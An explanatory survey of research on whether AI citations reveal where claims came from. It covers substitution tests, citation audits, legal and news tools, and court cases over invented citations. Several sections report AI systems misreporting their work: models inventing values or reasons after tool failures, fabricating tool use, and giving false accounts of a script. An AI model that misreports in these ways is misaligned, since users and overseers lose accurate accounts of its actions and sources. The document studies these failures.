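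*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), by van Dort and Heuss, examines how a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, adds citations. The researchers used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. They found the components that determine whether the model adds a citation, and concluded that these rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the sentence and the document refer to the same person or thing. Citations chosen this way will often lead to a relevant page, but the claim may not have come from that page.

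### Changing a fact and asking again

The substitution test from Abbas and colleagues measures more directly where an answer came from. It replaces a number in the retrieved passages, usually a year, with a false one. If the model still gives the original number, it must be relying on memory. The researchers change the passages' titles as well as their text. They skip cases where the question also contains the original number, and discard cases where the answer after the substitution gives neither number.

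In one case, the question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The researchers changed the film's year to 1952 in the passages. The model Qwen2.5-7B still dated the film to 1977, named Jerry Reed as the actor, and cited three passages. None of the passages still contained 1977, so the year came from the model's memory. The actor's name may have come from the passages, because the test only traces the year.

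The same model behaved differently when it was asked about the first iPhone and given passages edited to say 1967. It replied that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, which is absurd, but its citations were faithful.

Abbas and colleagues asked each of six open models 800 questions. The table shows how many of the claims the researchers could classify came from the model's memory, and how many of those had a citation.

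| Model | Parameters (billions) | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models attached citations to 93% to 98% of claims from the passages, about the same rate as for claims from memory. A citation is therefore almost no help in judging whether a claim came from memory. For Llama-3.1, 15.7% of all claims came from memory, compared with about 15% of claims with a citation.

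The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the year. With their usual shift of 18 to 40 years, the rate was 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 13.3% for the 14-billion one. The rates fell to 4.6% and 8.5% with a shift of two to five years, and rose to 16.3% and 17.6% with a shift of 120 to 200 years. A large shift can produce an implausible date, such as a Victorian date for a television series. A model is right to reject such a date, and it might have relied on the passage if the date had been plausible. The smallest shift therefore probably gives the best estimate of how often these models answer from memory in ordinary use.

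Such measurements are easy to get wrong. In the first version of the test, the researchers edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the right year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to remember it. Correcting this error roughly halved the measured rates.

In 140 answers, about a quarter of its records, the largest model gave the false date from the altered passage, but added the date it had in memory and a note that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. A reader who sees such a note learns that the source conflicts with the model's memory, which an ordinary citation would not show.

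### Why checking support doesn't reveal origin

Abbas and colleagues also tried software that judges whether a passage supports a claim, which could pick out claims from memory if those claims had weaker support. They scored it by how often it would rank a random claim from memory as less supported than a random claim from the passages. Guessing would score 0.5, and the software averaged 0.514.

They explain this by saying that a model writing from memory cites a passage that agrees with its claim, so the citation passes the check. This is a sound argument about ordinary retrieval, but in their experiment they had edited the passages, so every claim from memory contradicted the passage it cited. A person who compared 1977 with 1952 would have seen the contradiction, but the software missed it. The result shows that these checkers are poor at noticing a changed date. With unedited passages,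 even a perfect checker would not detect that a claim came from memory, because the page does support the claim.

Another method compares the model's uncertainty about the disputed number with and without the passages. It scored 0.79 on average, but its usefulness for marking sentences as "written from memory" depends on how many of the marks are right. If missing a claim from memory is *c* times as bad as wrongly marking a sound citation, marking helps only when the share of correct marks exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). When both errors are equally bad, more than half the marks must be right, but the best result was 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, more than a quarter must be right, and marking would have helped with some models, mainly the largest.

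This method detects which facts a model can produce without a passage, but the model can still take those facts from the passage when it has one. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the tested claims without any passages. When it had the edited passages, it followed them in 191 of those cases.

Nobody appears to have published substitution rates for current frontier models. The detection method needs probabilities that the models' developers don't expose, but the substitution test only requires control over the passages, so researchers could run it through an API. They would need another test for most explanations and lists, because these rarely contain a suitable number. Abbas and colleagues could use only about a fifth of the answers in two datasets of that kind.

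### How well newer models cite

*DeepStress* (2026) ran a similar test on whole answers, giving search agents (models that run their own searches) only documents that were wrong about the fact in question. The agents still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly, probably from memory, but got almost nothing right on BrowseComp-Plus, a harder test set. Users who ask about well-known facts are therefore more likely to get text from memory, even when the tool has just searched.

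Most recent audits instead measure whether the cited source supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. They then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it backed the specific claim. Another language model did the last two checks. The table shows four of the models.

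| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The linked page is nearly always about the right subject, so these citations look better than they are to a reader who only skims the page.

The last column may be too harsh because the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage and counted a claim as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. The models also ran in the researchers' own search system, so the figures don't measure how ChatGPT or Gemini perform for consumers.

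When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have too much material to combine. In this system, a longer search did not produce a better-sourced report, though users might reasonably assume it would.

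Entirely invented sources seem to be a smaller problem, but they still occur. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses these systems cited were fabricated. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations from agents working on biomedical questions. Only 0.7% were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. Unsupported claims are harder to catch than invented addresses, because the user has to read some of the cited paper instead of just clicking the link.

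Exact quotations give users firmer evidence of where a claim came from. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back clinical claims with quotations, and software checked that the words were in the source. Recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, supplied quotations that passed this check for 94% to 100% of their claims, compared with 34% for GPT-4.1 mini and 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A passing quotation shows that the quoted words come from the source rather than the model, but not that the model used them to reach its claim.

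### Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy tools that search databases of real cases and statutes. LexisNexis advertised that its tool provided "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

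"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" calls an answer misgrounded if it is true but cites a source that doesn't support it, and hallucinated if it is either false or misgrounded. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. These figures combine false answers with misgrounded ones, so they don't show how often only the citation was wrong.

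The examples show how a real link can mislead a careful reader. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. The case does discuss the law, so a lawyer who looked up only that passage would seem to have confirmed the answer. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI replied with a real case that someone else had decided.

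LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that these results predate LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 questions to ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four scored within four points of each other and beat a group of lawyers on accuracy. But the market leaders were missing, as *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes, so the test can't show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues examined have improved.

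### News search

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. Its researchers took excerpts from 200 articles and asked eight tools for the headline, publisher, date and web address of each article. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports the February 2025 results. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

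The tools rarely indicated that an answer might be wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled uncertainty in only 15 responses, and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages. Some tools found the right text but linked to a copy on another site, so a user might credit Yahoo News with an article from *USA Today*.

The researchers chose excerpts for which Google listed the original among its first three results, so the test favoured ordinary search. Some publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, although a tool that can't reach an article could still report that it can't. People don't often paste in an excerpt and ask for its source, but someone who has lost track of where a quotation came from might. In early 2025, most of these tools would probably have given them a wrong answer.

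### False reports of what a tool did

The text of an answer can also be misleading, for example if it attributes a figure to a database when the search returned nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, using fictional company records so that the model could not know the answers from training. They made Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool for each item, such as a bank balance, and made every call fail.

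The model misreported the outcome in 97 of 688 cases (14.1%). It either gave a value that the tool had not supplied or invented a reason for not having one, such as a policy against disclosing balances. This happened most often when the tool reported success but returned a blanked-out value (45.3%) or a corrupted one (23.3%), and almost never when the tool returned an error message.

The researchers call all of these responses dishonest, but the category includes answers that repeat the damaged text. A user who reads that the balance is "#Zx!!" can see that something went wrong, so the share of answers that would fool someone is probably lower than 14.1%.

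Misreports fell from 97 to 6 when an added instruction required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered. This suggests that the model could usually recognise a failed search but did not always mention it. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard instructions in nine software frameworks for building agents and found that none covered what a model should do when a tool fails.

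A research tool could show users the same kind of status line, which would tell them whether the search had worked but not which sentences came from the results. The status line would matter more for web research than for fictional bank accounts, because a model that fails to find a well-known fact can still give it correctly from memory, and the user would have no reason to suspect that the search had failed.

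Sometimes the search never runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined the incorrect runs of 13 models and found fabricated tool use in zero to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. In nearly all the commercial models' incorrect runs without a tool call, the model had written its tool request and final answer together. The surrounding software accepted the answer and stopped before the tool could run, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's result. The software was partly at fault, since one model called tools in 61% of runs with it and in 93.5% with a different interface.

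Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable way to find out what happened. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 gave accurate figures from a researcher's files but also a false description of one of the scripts. When challenged, it checked the files and called its false claims "statements I invented to sound complete". It was right that the description was false, but its explanation of why is also generated text, and the model may have no better access to its reasons than the researcher had. A log of the files it had opened would be better evidence of what happened.

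### Saying "I'm not sure"

Hedges in a model's replies can also warn users that an answer may be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, half the replies opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but..."). Participants could also use links and search the internet.

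| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Replies without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the replies | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the replies | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI replies | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of hedge could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that first-person hedges work better.

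The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Doubting the AI helped because it was wrong so often, and people with no AI did at least as well. With a tool that is usually right, random hedges would mostly make people doubt correct answers.

The hedges did not change how well people felt they understood the system. Participants in all three AI groups rated themselves about 4 out of 5 on knowing what its answers were based on and when they might be wrong. They also overstated how much they checked. They opened links for about a third of the questions but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. Some may have counted reading the link titles as reading the sources. One participant accepted an answer if the title agreed with it.

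In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had participants answer quiz questions with help from a chatbot that sometimes hedged and that cited either a relevant or a plainly unrelated source. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the reply began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. After opening an unrelated source, they accepted the answer 16% of the time, compared with 58% for a relevant one. Half the chatbot's answers were right whether or not the source was relevant, so participants probably rejected many right answers.

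Sohn and colleagues' study had only six participants. They report that hedges reduced acceptance more when the citation was unrelated, but the difference is six fewer accepted answers out of 60 compared with four fewer. The increase in checking is much larger and is worth testing in a proper experiment. Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of hedges on link clicks, but their participants could search elsewhere, unlike those in Sohn and colleagues' study.

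Hedges of this kind are about whether a claim is true, and a claim from memory can be both true and certain. In the bat example, there is no reason to doubt that most European bats hunt by echolocation, so the model would state this without a hedge and cite the survey. To show where the claim came from, the model would have to state that it had not taken the sentence from the survey, and neither experiment tested a statement like that.

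## Generated text reported as a retrieved record

A lawyer who cites a court decision in a brief tells the judge that the decision exists and that someone found it. If a language model made up the decision, the citation is a misreport, whether or not the lawyer knows it. Misreports can come from confusion, a failure to check, or concealment.

An honestly confused person believes that a document exists and that the tool found it. Someone who fails to check passes the text on without looking for the document, although a quick search would have shown that it wasn't there. Someone who conceals the source knows or strongly suspects that a model wrote the text, and hides this. Confusion and failure to check often occur together, since someone who is sure that a chatbot looks cases up sees little need to look them up again. A person can also start out confused and later conceal what they have learned.

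### Explanations given after the challenge

Courts mostly learn what people believed from the explanations they give after someone has noticed the error, when those explanations affect the penalty. US federal judges often have to find bad faith before they can use their inherent power to punish a lawyer, so a lawyer who wasn't confused has as much reason to claim confusion as one who was.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of honestly confused lawyers would say "I thought it was a search engine", and so would 60% of lawyers who knew it wasn't one. Hearing that explanation should then multiply the odds of honest confusion by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). Now suppose a log shows that a lawyer searched for a case before filing, found nothing, and cited it anyway. If 10% of the confused lawyers and 60% of the others would do that, the log divides the odds of honest confusion by six.

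People can also give a sincere explanation that is wrong, because they forget within a week which ideas came from a chatbot. The best evidence is therefore from before anyone complained.

| Kind of misreport | Earlier evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Honest confusion | A message telling a colleague that the chatbot "found" the cases; an attempt to order the full text |
| Failure to check | Research logs with no search for the cited cases; a model's draft that nobody changed |
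| Concealment | A failed search before filing; a later draft from which someone deleted the AI tool's name |

None of this evidence is conclusive. A log can show that a lawyer never opened a case, for example, but not why. The lawyer might have trusted the tool or been short of time.

### "Like a super search engine"

In March 2023, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, wrote a brief for a man suing the airline Avianca. It cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel (2023) later reconstructed what each lawyer had known and when.

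Schwartz testified that his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". His chat history, which he gave the court, is better evidence of what he believed. He first asked ChatGPT to "argue" that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, an odd request for a search engine. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", as if he expected search results. The history is consistent with his account, but someone who knew that ChatGPT composes its answers could have typed the same requests.

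He also looked for the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He testified that he thought ChatGPT was "finding that case somewhere", and that the case might be unpublished or hard to access. Someone who believes that chatbots look everything up can explain away a failed search by assuming the chatbot has access to more material, and so keep the belief when the search should have refuted it. It is unclear from the testimony whether Schwartz ran this search before the March brief or only before a later filing.

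His account became harder to believe as the weeks passed. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find. In April, the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca swore to an affidavit, which Schwartz had drafted, that attached excerpts and described them as what was "made available by online database", without naming the database. ChatGPT had generated the excerpts, so the two lawyers had presented generated text to a court as a retrieved record. Neither mentioned ChatGPT until 25 May.

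Schwartz also gave two accounts of the same evidence. He had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. In May, he offered the undated screenshots as proof that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable. In June, he said the replies had confirmed his growing suspicion that it was unreliable. A date on the screenshots might have shown which account was true.

Castel found that both lawyers acted in bad faith, citing "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. LoDuca had read none of the cases. He trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, and he falsely told the court he was on vacation to get more time. The judge remarked that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's reply. His finding of bad faith therefore rests largely on what they did after the challenge, and Schwartz may still have been honestly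 confused when he first opened ChatGPT.

Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave a similar explanation that December. He had passed invented citations to his attorney, who filed them. Cohen said in a declaration that he had understood Google Bard, the chatbot since renamed Gemini, to be "a super-charged search engine" (Fortune, 2023). He had lost his law licence five years earlier and said he no longer had access to formal legal research sources.

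Judge Jesse Furman found this belief surprising, given how much press coverage such tools had received, but according to Courthouse News he saw no reason to doubt that Cohen thought the cases were real. The Searchlight poll suggests the belief was probably less unusual than he supposed. But *Mata* had made the search-engine explanation public by the time Cohen spoke, so anyone in trouble could repeat it. This makes the explanation weaker evidence in later cases, even when it is true.

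### AI inside a legal database

In later cases, lawyers used AI tools that they had good reason to associate with real records. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at one firm used AI to write an outline for a brief and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who worked it into their draft. In his declaration, quoted by the ABA Journal, he named two legal products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, and a general chatbot, Google Gemini, as the sources of the AI text. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The public account does not trace each error to a tool, so the invented cases may have come from Gemini rather than the legal products.

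According to the order and declarations filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), the outline's author did not mention AI. A partner at the second firm swore that the email had not indicated where the citations came from, and that he had not doubted them because he respected the sender. He and his colleagues had mistaken a model's text for another lawyer's research, which did not involve any belief about how chatbots work. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

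Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, tried to read two of the cases and couldn't confirm them. When he asked about them, the lawyers sent back a brief without those two errors but with about half a dozen others. In the covering email, they thanked him for catching citations "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI. The partner later swore that he had attributed the errors to formatting and submission problems. Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered a fuller explanation.

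He accepted the lawyers' sworn statements but found that their collective conduct was reckless and therefore "tantamount to bad faith". He threw out the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. Such a finding by a court is poor evidence of concealment, because it can also cover people who failed to check.

The only AI tool involved in *United States v. Farris* was a legal product, CoCounsel, which is part of Westlaw. A court-appointed defence lawyer had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of his appeal brief. He told the court that he then worked on the draft for six hours. The brief cited real cases, but it contained three invented quotations and said that one decision had reversed a longer sentence when the decision had upheld it. A lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed these errors, and the name Westlaw may make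 even that check seem unnecessary. Magesh and colleagues had already found that legal AI tools make errors of this kind.

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The name predates the challenge and is good evidence that AI was involved. It is also some evidence against concealment, since a person hiding the AI would probably have renamed the file. It can't show what the lawyer thought CoCounsel did. He told the court that he was unfamiliar with the program and had failed to verify its draft. The court credited his candour but removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

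A citation to an invented case can also end up in a database. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, which the same court counts among recent AI missteps, the briefs cited a nonexistent decision called *Berg v. Knox Cnty.* According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the only document on Westlaw that cites it is the lawyers' own brief. A search for the name will now return that brief, which a hurried reader, or an AI tool that retrieves from the same collection, could take as confirmation that the case exists.

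Ordinary web search can cause the same confusion. A senior prosecutor in England cited *R v J*, a 2024 judgment that does not exist, three times in her April 2026 written record of a decision to keep prosecuting a child. The child's lawyers found the error after receiving the record in October. She then stated that she had meant a 2009 case. According to *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026), the High Court called her statement "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome, and it did not explain how the citation got into the record.

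Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may have mistaken an AI answer for a search result, which is easy to do when both appear on one page. But the Guardian reported the AI origin as its own understanding, and the court made no such finding. The written record shows what she relied on in April, but her browser history from that month would be better evidence of how she found it than a statement made in October.

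### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of such cases. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

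The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the latest quarters will probably gain cases that are added late. The list grew by 879 cases in about six months, from 1,455 on 17 May. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of the cases in those quarterly figures date from after 17 May, so the rest of the growth must come from older cases added late.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to count all fake citations. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, describes a barrister's separate British list, which reached 100 in October by combining suspected and confirmed cases.

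A false citation doesn't prove that anyone used AI. On 4 December 2026, Nebraska's highest court dealt with a brief that cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain where the cases came from, but she denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. She made the denial after the citations were challenged, so it doesn't rule AI out. The court did not decide whether she had used it. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out that a commercial tracker still listed the case as an AI incident.

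Even for confirmed cases, the public record often lacks the details needed to study the causes. Social Science Space reports that no particular model was identified in most incidents up to December 2025. Named tools included ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, and the AI products of Westlaw and LexisNexis. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who submitted such material were most often using chatbots, but that can describe only the cases in which someone identified the tool.

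Most of the cases in Charlotin's list involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. These people may know less about chatbots than lawyers do, or have more trouble accessing a legal database, a problem Schwartz and Cohen both said they had. They may also use chatbots more. Nobody can work out which group makes more mistakes per filing without knowing how many filings each group prepares with AI.

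Someone also had to notice each error before it could be listed. Avianca's lawyers did so in *Mata*, the judges in *Lacey* and *Farris*, and the child's lawyers in the English case. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff noticed fabricated quotations in a government lawyer's brief, and the court confirmed them as fabricated. An opponent who can't find a case will complain, but few people compare every quotation with its source, and looking up a real case won't reveal that a lawyer gave a false account of how they found it. If courts caught 60% of invented cases and 10% of invented quotations from real ones, and the two errors were equally common, the list would contain six invented cases for every invented quotation.

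The three kinds of misreport probably also differ in how often they are discovered. A person who hides AI use will try to remove the obvious signs and may replace the invented cases with real ones, which an honestly confused person has no reason to do. Court records may therefore overstate how common confusion is relative to successful concealment. They show that confusion, reliance on a colleague and skipped checks can each put generated text in front of a judge, but not how common each one is.

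### Invented references and missing records

Researchers also cite papers that do not exist. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning, and found at least 100 invented references in just over 50 of them, or about 1%. Its software flagged references that it could not match to real publications, and people then checked them. The papers' authors and peer reviewers had missed these errors. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding them, but readers can check each one by searching for the reference.

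These references are harder to interpret than the court cases because nobody questioned the authors under oath. One author may have asked a chatbot for papers and believed the reply. Another may have read a real paper, asked a chatbot to format the bibliography, and not noticed that it had changed the paper's title and author names. The second author had a source and misreported only its details. Reference-manager files and early drafts could show which happened.

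Archivists see the problem earlier, when people ask for the document. In late 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned researchers that AI tools can invent catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents. A manager at the Library of Virginia told Scientific American that AI had generated about 15% of the reference questions the library received by email. Her figure is an estimate from experience, and AI-written questions do not always ask for invented records.

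A request for a record is unusually good evidence of honest confusion, because hardly anyone would ask an archivist to fetch a document they knew to be fake, and people make the request before anyone has challenged them. They are also checking that the record exists, which the lawyers in *Lacey* did not do for their citations. A published judgment has a known place in a series, but an archive may hold boxes that nobody has catalogued item by item, so an archivist may have trouble saying firmly that a record does not exist. A requester who trusts the chatbot may then conclude that the archive has lost the record or is withholding it.

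### When the source is a news outlet

AI assistants also name news organisations as the source of claims they did not make. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters rate about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers, and at least one significant problem of some kind in 45%. The answers date from mid-2025, so the rates may not hold for current assistants.

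Someone who repeats such an answer as "the BBC reported" misreports in good faith, because the tool misled them. Journalists can make the mistake too. Willison quotes a New York Times correction explaining that a remark the paper had attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI-generated summary of his views. The correction doesn't show whether the reporter thought the tool had found a quotation or never considered where the words came from.

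Separate BBC audience research in 2025 found that people who see errors in AI news summaries blame the news provider as well as the AI developer. This blame harms an outlet that made no mistake, but it is only indirect evidence that readers are confused about the text's origin. Some may think the BBC wrote the false sentence, while others may know that an assistant wrote it and still hold the BBC responsible for letting its name appear there. Researchers could distinguish these groups by asking readers who wrote the sentence before asking who is to blame for it.

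## Labels that say text is AI-generated

Some of the people who passed off generated text as a court decision or a quotation might have hesitated if the text had been labeled "AI-generated". This label is process-based, meaning that it describes how someone produced the content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels in social media, distinguishes process-based labels from harm-based ones, which warn that the content may mislead.

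If the tool put that label above its four-sentence answer about bats, the label would be right about three of the sentences but wrong about the quotation, which the wildlife trust wrote. It would not show where the information came from, because it would cover both the sixty summer nights of fieldwork, which came from the survey, and echolocation, which came from the model's parametric memory. A reader who took "AI-generated" to mean "not from a document" would be wrong about the quotation, the fieldwork and the sentence on midnight, which drew on two documents.

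Labelling each sentence would not solve this if the labels still showed whether AI wrote the text. The quotation would lose its label, but the other three sentences would keep theirs even though their information came from different places. Telling them apart would require labels that show where the information came from, and nearly all the research is on labels that show who or what wrote the text.

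Even a well-chosen label can fail. Readers may overlook it, misunderstand it, understand it without changing what they believe, or forget it.

### Noticing the label

When a sentence below a short text named ChatGPT as the author, more than half of König and colleagues' readers missed it. Placing the label more prominently probably helps, but some people still miss it. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) put disclosures at the top of news articles and told 40 people on a research campus to read the disclosures. Six of them (15%) still said they had not noticed or not read the disclosure in at least one session. The share is probably higher among people who know less about AI and are not told to read the disclosure.

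The researchers left those six out of their analysis. The others read four articles without a disclosure, then eight with either a one-line disclosure or a paragraph explaining what the AI had done and how editors had checked it. Readers in the one-line group spent about 19% longer looking at the page than readers in the detailed group. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a vague line makes readers search the article for signs of AI. But the eye-tracking results included only about 15 people per group, so a few slow readers could have produced the difference. The measurements also covered the whole page, so they don't show how long anyone looked at the label.

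Search engines had a similar problem with advertisements, which they label and show among ordinary results. Dirk Lewandowski and his colleagues showed internet users screenshots of Google results pages, and few could reliably tell the advertisements from the other results. Those pages were simpler than an AI answer, which can mix sources within a sentence, because each advertisement was a separate item with its own label.

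### Understanding the label

A label's wording affects how people interpret it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, describes earlier research in which people correctly associated "AI generated" with AI content but thought "deepfake" and "manipulated" meant that someone intended to mislead them.

Readers of a text may also be unsure how much of the work the AI did. Prajod and colleagues tested short disclosures, one of which referred to an AI tool adding "an extra layer to the editing process". Several participants found the short disclosures ambiguous, and one doubted that their mother would understand the "extra layer" line.

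Readers may assume that text labelled as AI-generated was produced entirely by AI. Prajod and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi (2024), in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. Altay and Gilardi attribute the lower ratings to readers assuming full automation. Users of a research tool who made the same assumption might conclude that the answer was not based on any document, and so ignore a real source.

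### Changing what readers believe

Readers can know that AI wrote a text and still be persuaded by it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this with American adults. In the first, 603 people read either an unrelated article or a one-sided ChatGPT article arguing for trickle-down economics. The byline on the ChatGPT article named either ChatGPT or a person, "Alex Kennedy", and the instructions repeated the name twice in bold so participants would notice it. Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about economics.

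The article influenced people under both bylines, with no significant difference between them. Some participants who saw the ChatGPT byline also saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others first read a 174-word warning about why AI text can be biased or false.

The second experiment, with 620 people, used a new article containing invented experts and statistics. It tested a longer warning, a correction, shown after the article, that summarised the main criticisms of the theory, and both together. The table shows how much each measure reduced the article's influence in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

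| Measure | Experiment | Reduction in influence (*d*) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer after the article | 1 | 0.07 | No |
| Warning about AI before it | 1 | 0.07 | No |
| Longer warning before it | 2 | 0.25 | No |
| Correction after it | 2 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Longer warning and correction | 2 | 0.65 | Yes |

Spearing and colleagues report the figures 0.25 and 0.36. The other three follow from their test statistics if the groups were about equal in size.

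The warnings lowered people's general trust in AI text in both experiments, but did not reliably protect them from the article's influence. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article, and the correction partly explained this. However, the effects of the correction and the longer warning did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that correcting works better than warning.

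By the same calculation, the article alone had an effect of about 0.85, and the combination removed roughly three quarters of it. The paper also concludes that the combination eliminated the article's influence entirely, but the remaining effect could be due to chance or could be real and too small for the study to detect.

A correction also requires someone to know what is wrong with the text, whereas a tool can add a label automatically. A correction cannot help with a sentence like the one on echolocation, which is true but did not come from the survey.

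*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar result from a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy shifted people's views by almost 10 points whether the label credited an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief can't explain why the labels made no difference.

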